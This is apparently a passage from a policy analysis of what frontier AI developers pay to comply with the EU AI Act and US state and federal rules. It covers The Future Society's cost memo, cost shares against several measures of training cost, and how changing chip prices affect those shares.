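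An evaluation takes one month, or three months at 10^26 FLOP. A model that fails needs a second evaluation, which the memo assumes it will pass. The assumed chance of failing the first evaluation is 10 percent at 10^24 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^25, 75 percent for GPT-4 and 90 percent at 10^26. At 10^25 FLOP, the expected cost is therefore that of 1.5 evaluations at €92,000 each, or €138,000.

The last item is a flat €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, which is the set of internal procedures a company uses to ensure and prove that it complies. The figures come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act for uses such as health care and policing. The Future Society reasoned that general-purpose models are more complex than those systems but that Article 28b required less, and it assumed that these differences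 canceled out.

| Item | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,028,439 | €1,414,243 |

The total rises by about 70 percent while compute rises a hundredfold. This is consistent with compliance cost being mostly fixed, but it isn't evidence for it, because The Future Society chose the figures for how much longer testing takes and how often models fail. It consulted experts at AI companies and evaluation organizations and used OpenAI's published account of testing GPT-4, but it describes its calculations as "back-of-the-envelope".

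Some of the quantities look low. At 10^26 FLOP, the estimate includes only 30 working days of outside experts' time for each evaluation of a model more powerful than any that existed in 2023. If five experts instead worked on each evaluation full time for three months, or about 325 expert-days, the total cost would rise from about $1.5 million to $3.2 million, assuming the same 90 percent chance of a repeat. (Conversions in this section use $1.08 per euro, the rate implied by the memo's figures.) The evaluation costs also exclude chip time, although testing a model requires running it.

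Even so, doubling the bill would barely change the memo's result. At 10^26 FLOP, $3.2 million is still only 0.15 percent of its denominator.

### What the memo divides by

The Future Society estimates a total investment of €457 million for GPT-4. It assumes OpenAI needed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, which comes to about €289 million. Networking and other hardware add €124 million, assuming chips make up 70 percent of a cluster's price. Labor adds €41 million, which is half of what OpenAI reportedly spent on all its staff in 2022, and energy adds less than €2 million.

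For the other sizes, the memo scales hardware and energy in proportion to compute and keeps labor at €41 million. The resulting totals are €61 million at 10^24 FLOP, €234 million at 10^25 and €1.99 billion at 10^26. The memo's percentages match these totals only if the compliance cost is added to the denominator. Leaving it out raises 1.34 percent to 1.36 percent and 0.22 percent to 0.23 percent, which makes no practical difference.

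The memo's hardware estimate for GPT-4, about $446 million, is not too high as a purchase price, since Cottier and colleagues later estimated $800 million for the same cluster. The problem is that the memo charges the whole cluster to one model. The Future Society defends this choice by arguing that capital is the real bottleneck for a developer, that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for a frontier training run, and that leading developers were buying their own chips anyway.

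These reasons are more relevant to who can afford to enter the market than to the burden of compliance for one model. A cluster that works for three years has time for about twelve 90-day runs. If a 10^25 FLOP model is charged one-twelfth of the hardware cost and the same year of labor, the memo's €234 million falls to €58 million, and the compliance share rises from 0.42 percent to 1.7 percent.

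The memo addresses part of this objection. It leaves out the remaining value of the chips, but also that of compliance, such as a better reputation and easier access to business customers. A quality management system does outlast the model it was built for. At 10^25 FLOP, though, 63 percent of the compliance cost is for evaluating one particular model, and those results are much less reusable than a cluster of chips.

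Labor affects the share most at the low end of compute. The €41 million is 68 percent of the total investment at 10^24 FLOP, so the 1.34 percent figure depends on the assumption that a small model takes half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. Without labor, the share would be 4.3 percent. At 10^26 FLOP, labor is only 2 percent of the total, whereas Cottier and colleagues put staff at 29 to 49 percent when they counted hardware by depreciation. Frontier developers are also much larger than they were in 2022, so €41 million is probably too low for most of them now.

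### The same bill over other denominators

The table below uses the memo's compliance cost ($1.06 million at 10^25 FLOP and $1.53 million at 10^26) and varies only the training cost. The lower rental prices are Clark's rounded estimates, and the higher ones are March 2026 contract prices, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. The labor cost is the memo's €41 million, or about $45 million.

| Denominator | Cost at 10^25 FLOP | Share | Cost at 10^26 FLOP | Share |
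|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's total investment | $253 million | 0.42% | $2.15 billion | 0.07% |
| Rent at March 2026 prices, plus labor | $61 million | 1.7% | $210 million | 0.7% |
| Rent at Clark's estimate, plus labor | $55 million | 1.9% | $145 million | 1.1% |
| Rent at March 2026 prices | $16.5 million | 6.4% | $165 million | 0.9% |
| Rent at Clark's estimate | $10 million | 10.6% | $100 million | 1.5% |

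Chip rent plus labor is the fairest denominator for this compliance cost, because most of the cost pays people to test and document a particular model, and the denominator covers the people and chips that produced that model. It still omits experiments and failed projects. A developer that does one 10^25 FLOP run a year spends $73 million to $172 million a year on research computing, as estimated earlier. The compliance cost is between 0.6 and 1.5 percent of that spending.

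A developer with a smaller payroll would have a higher share, and such developers are the most likely to be just above the European threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, halving the labor figure and using Clark's rental estimate raises the share from 1.9 to 3.3 percent.

Belfield cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4's training run cost $41 million. The memo's compliance cost for GPT-4 is 2.7 percent of that, about twelve times the published 0.22 percent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also cites Epoch AI and puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at "tens of millions of Euros". If that means between €20 million and €90 million, the memo's compliance cost is 1.1 to 4.9 percent of the training cost.

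The change most weakens the case for strict rules at 10^24 FLOP. Renting the compute for a final training run of that size costs about $1 million to $1.65 million, and the memo's estimated compliance cost is $890,000, or 54 to 89 percent of the rent. The companies that The Future Society listed at that level in 2023 included Google, Microsoft and Baidu, which could easily pay it. A startup training one such model today would find it harder. The final Act's threshold is ten times higher, so the memo's lowest tier never became law.

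### The draft it priced and the rules in force

Article 28b included requirements that were not in the memo's cost estimate. Developers would also have had to check their training data for bias and unsuitable sources, maintain cybersecurity, measure energy use, register each model in a European database and keep its documentation available for ten years. Developers of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

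The Future Society left these out because it wanted to count only the costs that Article 28b would newly create, and it considered several of the duties existing practice. That is the right definition of compliance cost, but the omitted duties may still add some, and cybersecurity is the most likely to. A company could spend far more than €1 million protecting its model from theft, and how much of that spending the law causes depends on how careful the company already was.

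The final Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not contain. Heim and Koessler note that a developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This notification costs little by comparison.

The details are in the Code of Practice, which the EU published in 2025, well after the memo. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following it takes a good deal of organizational work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes only the eighth commitment, which covers who is responsible for systemic risk inside a company.

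Under that commitment, a developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The memo's five temporary staff might cover some of this work, but they would not cover a permanent risk function, whose cost continues between model releases. The memo also includes nothing for the computing power.

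Large developers already take some of the measures in the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the published frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and collects relevant passages for individual measures. A close match suggests that complying would add little to those companies' costs, although a published commitment doesn't show what a company spends to keep it.

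The memo also omits the cost of dealing with the regulator. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, allowing it to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The prospect of a fine is a reason to spend more on lawyers and documentation, though fines themselves are not compliance costs, since a company that complies doesn't pay them.

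The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Each company has to spend staff time answering them, and how much depends partly on the regulator.

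### How large would the bill have to be?

The memo probably underestimates the cost of complying with the current rules, at least for a developer with no safety team, but it's hard to estimate by how much. It is more useful to calculate how high the cost would have to be to reach 1 percent or 5 percent of each denominator.

| Denominator | 1% at 10^25 FLOP | 5% at 10^25 FLOP | 1% at 10^26 FLOP | 5% at 10^26 FLOP |
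|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's total investment | $2.5 million | $12.7 million | $21.5 million | $108 million |
| Rent at March 2026 prices, plus labor | $0.61 million | $3.1 million | $2.1 million | $10.5 million |
| Rent at Clark's estimate, plus labor | $0.55 million | $2.7 million | $1.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Rent at March 2026 prices | $0.17 million | $0.83 million | $1.7 million | $8.3 million |
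| Rent at Clark's estimate | $0.10 million | $0.50 million | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |

With the memo's own figure for training cost, its conclusion can hold even if compliance cost is much higher than estimated. Compliance cost would have to be 12 times as high to reach 5 percent of training cost at 10^25 FLOP, and 70 times as high at 10^26. If training cost is instead calculated as rent at Clark's estimate plus labor, compliance cost would have to be only 2.6 times as high at 10^25 and 4.7 times as high at 10^26.

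The five people on the memo's team earn an average of about €290,000 a year. At that salary, 5 percent of the memo's total investment at 10^25 FLOP would employ 40 people for a year, and 5 percent of Clark's rent plus labor would employ about nine. At 10^26 FLOP, the numbers are more than 340 and about 23. A compliance staff of 340 is implausible, but a staff of nine is quite plausible for a company that has to evaluate a model, maintain a safety framework, report incidents and answer regulators, so a 5 percent share at the European threshold is plausible too.

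Cost estimates made before a law takes effect can be far off. Barczentewicz (2025) argues in *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* that the cost of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, has far exceeded the official forecasts. The analysis draws on workshops with the regulated companies, which have an incentive to describe the costs as high. That law also forces companies to redesign products, whereas most of the AI Act's duties for models involve testing, documentation and security. A similar overrun is therefore less likely for the AI Act, though costs two or three times the estimate would already matter at 10^25 FLOP.

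### Later estimates

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the final general-purpose model rules. When the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act in November 2025, the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledged that "there are no reliable calculations for compliance costs" because most of the Act did not yet apply. The duties for general-purpose models had been in force for less than four months.

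The document does estimate that the amendments would save roughly €297 million to €433 million a year. Nearly all of the savings would come from delaying the rules for high-risk systems and dropping a requirement that companies train their staff in AI. The table of savings has no line for the duties of model developers. The European Commission also surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, but it received only 44 responses, and the cost questions it reports concern staff training and high-risk systems.

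The survey gives some idea of how much unclear rules can add to compliance costs. The European Commission used the answers to estimate that compliance for high-risk systems would cost 34 percent more without harmonized technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet a legal requirement. With the same increase, the memo's bill at 10^25 FLOP would rise from 1.9 to 2.6 percent of Clark's rent plus labor.

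The figures that academics and business groups quote for the AI Act are mostly for high-risk systems as well:

- *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the Commission's original estimate that the Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system.
- *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues of up to 17 percent of the total expense of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system.
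- Helzer, in an article for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gives €300,000 to €400,000 in initial costs for a small company, plus €29,277 a year for each system.

These percentages are much higher than the memo's largely because the systems are much cheaper to build than a frontier model. A yearly cost of €29,277 would be 17 percent of the cost of a system built for about €172,000, but 0.3 percent of the cost of a €10 million training run. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 17 percent as the burden on a developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP.

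The euro amounts are more informative, and they vary with what a company already does. In its 2025 document, the European Commission says its original impact assessment found a maximum cost of about €10,000 for a high-risk system if the company follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Helzer attributes the €300,000 to €400,000 to the same assessment. The difference is close to the €330,000 cost of a quality management system, a figure The Future Society took from the assessment, and a company that already has such a system doesn't need to buy one. The memo includes the full amount for every developer, which errs on the high side for Google and is about right for a newcomer.

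Critics of the general-purpose rules have not offered a competing estimate. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) calls the compliance costs "significant" but gives figures only for the possible fines and the market position of American companies. Nagrath also cites an Epoch AI count of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed 10^25 FLOP, seven of them American and one European. In 2023, The Future Society counted two, OpenAI and, tentatively, Inflection.

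At least 12 companies could therefore know what complying with the European rules costs them, and their own figures would be better evidence than any outside estimate. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029.

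## What do estimates for US laws show, and which costs do they leave out?

The published estimates for US laws count hours of paperwork. The highest estimate comes to less than 0.3 percent of a $100 million training budget at a lawyer's average wage, and about 1.1 percent at nearly $400 an hour. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of other compliance work and its effects, such as security, safeguards and delayed releases, any one of which could cost more than the paperwork.

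### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations or own very large computing clusters. The rule would have implemented the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

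Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS about any such training or cluster, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security around it, who owned the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to follow-up questions. The estimate is low partly because the rule would have required companies to report test results but not to run the tests.

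BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, reasoning that only "well-resourced" technology companies would be above the thresholds. This is the usual argument for a compute threshold, and BIS made it without calculating a cost share or converting the hours into dollars.

The commonly quoted figure of 333 hours per company comes from dividing a total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies. This is the smallest possible average, because 15 is the largest possible number of companies, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) calls it the maximum BIS expected for each company. With five companies, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

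Trade associations objected that the estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, and the Chamber reported that its members held the same view. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, warned that quarterly reporting would impose significant operational burdens. None of the three gave its own estimate. The Chamber wanted annual rather than quarterly reports, and CCIA would have accepted two a year.

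The Chamber listed five groups of staff who would have to contribute: the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support those teams. Split evenly, 333 hours a year would give each group about 17 hours a quarter. That is little time to describe a frontier training run and its security to the government, so the associations were probably right that the figure was low. But even ten times as many hours would cost only about $335,000 a year at $100.61 an hour, the average lawyer's wage in a California study of privacy rules.

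Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, repeats what seems to be the only dollar estimate anyone has given for the rule. Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, so the estimate doesn't come from a frontier developer describing its own costs. Even the upper figure is only 0.8 percent of $100 million.

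Official burden estimates can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### What language models estimated

Rinehart, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours that compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. For the Commerce rule's first year, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

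In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) applied a similar method to a draft of New York's RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. At about 2,080 hours a year for a full-time job, the first year would take about 0.5 to 1.35 full-time employees.

The table converts the hours to dollars at two hourly rates that Rinehart quotes in the earlier article: the lawyer's wage of $100.61 and a market rate of $395 for contract software engineers. The $395 rate is close to what The Future Society assumed for outside experts, $3,000 a day, or $375 an hour over an eight-hour day.

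| Estimate | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official total divided by 15 | 333 | $34,000 | $132,000 | 0.03% to 0.13% |
| Commerce rule, language models, first year | 280 to 1,140 | $28,000 to $115,000 | $111,000 to $450,000 | 0.03% to 0.45% |
| RAISE draft, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 | $108,000 to $283,000 | $423,000 to $1.11 million | 0.11% to 1.1% |
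| RAISE draft, each later year | 280 to 1,600 | $28,000 to $161,000 | $111,000 to $632,000 | 0.03% to 0.63% |

The RAISE draft covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on computing, so these shares are for the smallest covered company. They compare one year of paperwork with spending that may have happened only once. A company that trained a single $100 million model and kept it on sale for three years would need up to 6,010 hours of paperwork in total, which would cost 0.6 percent of the training cost at the lower rate and 2.4 percent at the higher one.

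Rinehart argues that the wide range of estimated hours shows how unpredictable the law's costs would be, but it may only show that the models' estimates were based on different companies. Rinehart notes that the models' answers broke the work into different tasks, and that Claude's, for instance, gave more detail on training and technical evaluation. The estimates also differed for California's privacy rules, where ChatGPT gave 90 to 250 hours for a risk assessment and Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580. Estimating hours with these models seems to produce differences this large whether or not the law is vague.

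Even if the three models had agreed, their answers would have been weak evidence, because they learned from overlapping text that may include the official estimates. There were also no records of actual compliance costs for them to learn from, because no company had yet complied with these laws. A better test would be to ask the models about older rules whose costs are known and compare their answers with those costs.

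Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which is a fair description. He also concludes that official projections may be too optimistic. The estimates for the Commerce rule don't support this very well, since one model's was below the official figure, one was slightly above it and one was more than three times that figure.

The draft also differed from the law that New York adopted, so the estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours doesn't apply to the final version. Rinehart's list of the draft's duties includes regular outside audits, five years of test records, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a final version that drops those items and adds others, such as a quarterly summary of the risks from using models internally.

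### What sponsors and state analysts have said

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the bill was not too onerous but gave no cost figure. In a 2025 podcast interview about an early draft (The Cognitive Revolution, *The RAISE Act*), he said companies had largely committed to the same measures already and in many cases were carrying them out. He expected the bill to cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

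*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a close reading of the bill that the legislature passed, puts the added difficulty at "a tiny fraction of overall costs", again without a calculation. Mowshowitz, a commentator who strongly supported the bill, expected most affected companies to add only a description of the tests they planned to run, and said that two sentences could be enough to report a safety incident. But a company first has to notice the incident and decide whether it meets the legal definition, which takes more work than writing the report.

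In California, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated the state's costs when it analyzed SB 53 in August 2025. The state Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee did not estimate developers' costs, although the bill as then drafted would have required them to pay for yearly audits from 2030.

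Estimates based on compliance hours leave out what large developers will pay toward New York's oversight office. If the office cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. That is more than the highest estimate for a year of RAISE paperwork at a lawyer's wage.

### Costs outside the paperwork

Testing a model takes chips as well as people. No state law sets an amount of testing, but as an illustration, using 1,000 H100 chips for two weeks would cost about $790,000 at the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour per chip. That is 0.5 percent of the rent for a 10^26 FLOP training run and nearly 5 percent for a 10^25 FLOP run. Testing cost grows with the model, but more slowly than training cost. If a developer enlarges a model and its training data in equal proportion, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, and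 running the same tests on it costs roughly 3.2 times as much. Testing's share of training cost would then fall as models grow, unless more capable models also need longer tests.

Protecting the model's parameters from theft could cost far more. Bores said in the podcast that normal corporate security was probably not enough for these models, and the draft required developers to plan for attacks by governments. Twenty additional security engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 6 percent of a $100 million training budget. Some of this cost is fixed, because even a small developer needs a basic security team, but the rest grows with the developer and its models. The final New York law requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased parameters and to follow it. It doesn't prescribe a level of security, so it's unclear how much of the $6 million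 would result from the law.

The cost of safeguards on a finished model, such as misuse monitoring and filters that block dangerous answers, grows with the number of users. A filter that added 1 percent to the cost of serving customers would have cost Anthropic about $27 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $2.7 billion for that year's inference. Dividing such a cost by the cost of a training run is misleading, because a popular model can run for years after training ends. The better comparison is with revenue or the cost of serving customers.

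The cost of a delayed release depends on how much the model would have earned, not on how much it cost to train. If a company has $500 million in yearly revenue, the point at which the heavier duties begin in California and New York, and a tenth of that revenue depends on its next model, a 30-day delay would postpone about $4.1 million in sales, or lose them if customers went to a competitor. Neither state requires a developer to wait for permission, but the developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model, so the delay is however long the report takes to finish after everything else is ready. The RAISE Act as first passed carried a greater risk of delay because it banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a cautious company might have waited a long time to be sure its model didn't.

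Estimates based on hour counts also assume that companies can hire the labor they need at the going wage. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a developer that assigns one of them to compliance loses the other work that person would have done. The number of specialists a company needs depends only partly on its size, since even a small developer needs some. Their wages rise as more laws require their work and more companies compete to hire them.

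Illinois will increase that demand with a law requiring yearly independent audits of AI companies' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). No other American jurisdiction requires such audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), written while the bill was pending, objected that nobody had the infrastructure to carry them out credibly. A yearly audit that took 100 days of expert time at $3,000 a day would cost $300,000. This cost depends less on a developer's size than the others do, because auditors check whether a company follows its safety framework, and reading a framework takes about as long at a small developer as at a large one.

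### Several laws at once

The cost of overlapping laws grows with the number of jurisdictions rather than the size of the model. If the RAISE draft's highest first-year estimate of 2,810 hours applied separately in three states, the total would be 8,430 hours, or $3.3 million at $395 an hour. If the second and third states each added a quarter as much work as the first, the total would be 4,215 hours, or $1.7 million.

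California and New York are closer to the second case. Morrison Foerster found that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that a company that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. This is a nuisance for a company with many investors, but the burden doesn't depend on the size of its models.

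CCIA warned that differences between the two states' bills could create "a plethora of compliance questions". But it was comparing an earlier version of New York's bill, and the 2026 amendment removed much of the difference. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes a messier case, in which a hiring tool must meet separate rules on record-keeping, impact assessments and bias audits in California, Colorado and New York City. Those rules apply to companies that use AI to make decisions about people, so they are weak evidence about laws for frontier developers.

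More states may pass laws, but the duties will probably be similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, reflected in the three enacted laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, proposes that developers prepare the Code's model report, add outside evaluations and security reviews, and use the combined report to satisfy several laws. Regulators would have to accept that report. New York's office can already accept compliance with designated federal rules for some of its reporting duties.

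### Which costs does the law cause?

Many of these costs would exist without any law. If a developer already spends $5 million a year testing its models and would have kept doing so, a law that requires the tests adds only the cost of putting the results into the required form.

A law removes a company's option to stop testing, and Bores considered this the main purpose of the RAISE Act. He worried that a company two months behind its competitors would skip a test it had promised to run. Suppose a developer would otherwise have a 20 percent chance each year of abandoning its $5 million testing program. Requiring the program then costs the developer $1 million a year on average, even though in most years it would have spent the money anyway. The real cost could be higher, because a company is most likely to want to skip a test when waiting for the result is most expensive.

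This makes it hard to argue both that the law costs companies nothing and that it makes them much safer. If every developer would have done the work anyway, the law adds almost no cost, but it also adds little benefit beyond what the public learns. Both the cost and the benefit come mainly from cases where the law changes what a company does in a given year.

Publishing a framework also commits a company to it more firmly. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework is one such violation. A company might respond by promising less, which would reduce both its compliance cost and the law's usefulness.

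The baseline also depends on which other laws exist. Suppose a safety framework costs $500,000 a year to maintain and the EU, California and New York all require one. Each law adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, because the other two would require the framework anyway, but the three together cost $500,000 a year. Defenders of a single law can fairly cite its near-zero added cost, but a developer deciding whether to cross the threshold has to pay the full amount.

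### Can a small share still slow development?

Critics argue that the average share leaves out the cost of delays, since a cheap requirement can hold up expensive work. If compliance work left the 32,500 chips of a 90-day, 10^26 FLOP run idle for one week, the rent alone would be about $12.8 million, or nearly 8 percent of the cost of the run. The Chamber's list of contributors to the Commerce reports includes some of the people who keep a run going.

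A reasonably well-managed company would not leave 32,500 chips idle over a report, however, because quarterly deadlines are known in advance and the chips can do other research in the meantime. Slower decisions are a more realistic concern, especially when a company isn't sure what the law requires. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, her memorandum warned of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Rinehart similarly complained that, under the draft, a developer whose model had passed an independent audit would still have to satisfy a separate standard of reasonableness before release.

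The usual reply is that the state laws now mainly require disclosure. A developer can put its transparency report inside the system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with each new model. The American Enterprise Institute, usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that detailed reports could expose trade secrets. New York's law lets developers redact trade secrets if they justify the redactions and keep records, which takes some lawyers' time.

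The reply works well for California and for New York's final law, where a company mostly decides what to test and must report it honestly, though New York's office can still add reporting requirements by regulation. It works less well for Illinois, which also requires audits. In the EU, developers above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, so costs beyond paperwork apply to training runs about a tenth as expensive as those at the state laws' thresholds.

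## What happens to the cost share as compute prices change?

As compute gets cheaper, compliance takes up a larger share of training cost for a developer whose model only just crosses a fixed FLOP threshold. The share falls for frontier developers because their training budgets are growing. If a run at the threshold costs $100 million today and a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year, a fixed compliance cost of $1.5 million rises from 1.5 percent of the run's cost to 7.4 percent in four years. For a frontier developer whose training costs start at the same level and rise about 3.5-fold a year, the share falls to about 0.1 percent in two years. Chip rents have risen over the past year, however, so the share has fallen even at the threshold for developers who rent.

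### Two developers with the same starting point

The growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Its 49 percent figure is the yearly increase since 2023 in performance per dollar, averaged across spending on new AI chips and adjusted for inflation. The dashboard also reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. These rates are consistent, since five times the compute at 1.49 times the performance per dollar costs about 3.4 times as much.

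The table starts both developers at $100 million, although frontier runs already cost more than that, and keeps the compliance cost at $1.5 million.

| Years from now | Run at 10^26 FLOP | Cost share | Frontier run | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.5% | $100 million | 1.5% |
| 2 | $45 million | 3.3% | $1.2 billion | 0.12% |
| 4 | $20 million | 7.4% | $15 billion | 0.01% |

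The frontier result doesn't depend much on the growth rate. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of the largest training runs would double about every 10 months, or grow 2.3-fold a year. At that slower pace, the share would still fall from 1.5 percent to 0.28 percent in two years. If the cost of a run grew 3.5-fold a year, a frontier developer's compliance cost would have to reach $18 million in two years to stay at 1.5 percent. That could happen if laws began to require much stronger security, but it is far more than any published estimate of the cost of testing and paperwork.

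The cost share at the threshold is more sensitive to the rate of price-performance improvement. If the gain were 30 percent a year instead of 49, the share after four years would be 4.3 percent. Epoch AI notes that chip price-performance was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Based on the trend up to then, a fixed FLOP threshold would have seemed much less worrying in mid-2024.

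Only the fixed part of compliance grows as a share:

cost share after t years = (fixed cost / today's run cost) × 1.49^t + scaling rate

The cost of chip time for testing scales with training cost here, because the same price decline makes both cheaper. If half of the $1.5 million were chip time, the share after four years would be about 4.4 percent. The rest of the bill is mostly salaries, which don't fall with chip prices.

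Including salaries also makes development cost fall more slowly as compute prices drop. With the $45 million of labor from The Future Society's memo included, compliance's share of development cost at 10^26 FLOP rises only from 1.0 to 2.3 percent in four years. Including labor makes a larger difference at the European threshold. With the memo's $1.06 million compliance cost and Clark's $10 million figure for chip rental, compliance rises from 11 to 52 percent of the rent in four years, but only from 1.9 to 2.3 percent of rent plus labor, because by then the chips are a minor expense.

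That is reassuring only for a developer with a $45 million payroll. If the rental price of 10^25 FLOP fell to $2 million, a startup with a $5 million payroll could then afford the run, and the same compliance bill would be 15 percent of its combined spending on compute and salaries.

### Chip rents have risen

Chip rental prices have not fallen lately. The one-year H100 contract that SemiAnalysis tracks rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at specialized cloud companies was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate that week was $3.53.

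Advertised rates were higher still in November. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $3.92 an hour for an on-demand H100 and $3.26 for a reserved one. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents were still rising in the last week of the month.

The table applies these prices to the 70 million chip-hours of a 16-bit run at 10^26 FLOP.

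| Price measure | Price per chip-hour | Rent for the run | $1.5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million | 1.3% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million | 0.9% |
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million | 0.8% |
| Advertised reserved rate, November 2026 | $3.26 | $229 million | 0.7% |
| Advertised on-demand rate, November 2026 | $3.92 | $275 million | 0.5% |

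These rows come from different surveys and don't form a single trend. The advertised rates leave out negotiated contracts, and a company renting 32,500 chips for three months would negotiate its price. Still, every measure from 2026 is well above the October 2025 contract price. If rents had instead fallen in line with Epoch AI's 49 percent figure, an H100 would have cost about $1.14 an hour by October 2026, the run would have cost $80 million, and the share would have been 1.9 percent.

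Rents can rise even as chips improve. Epoch AI's figure compares the performance of new chips with their purchase price, while the rent on an H100 depends on the current supply of and demand for computing power. Better chips lower the rent on older ones only when there are enough of the better chips to meet demand.

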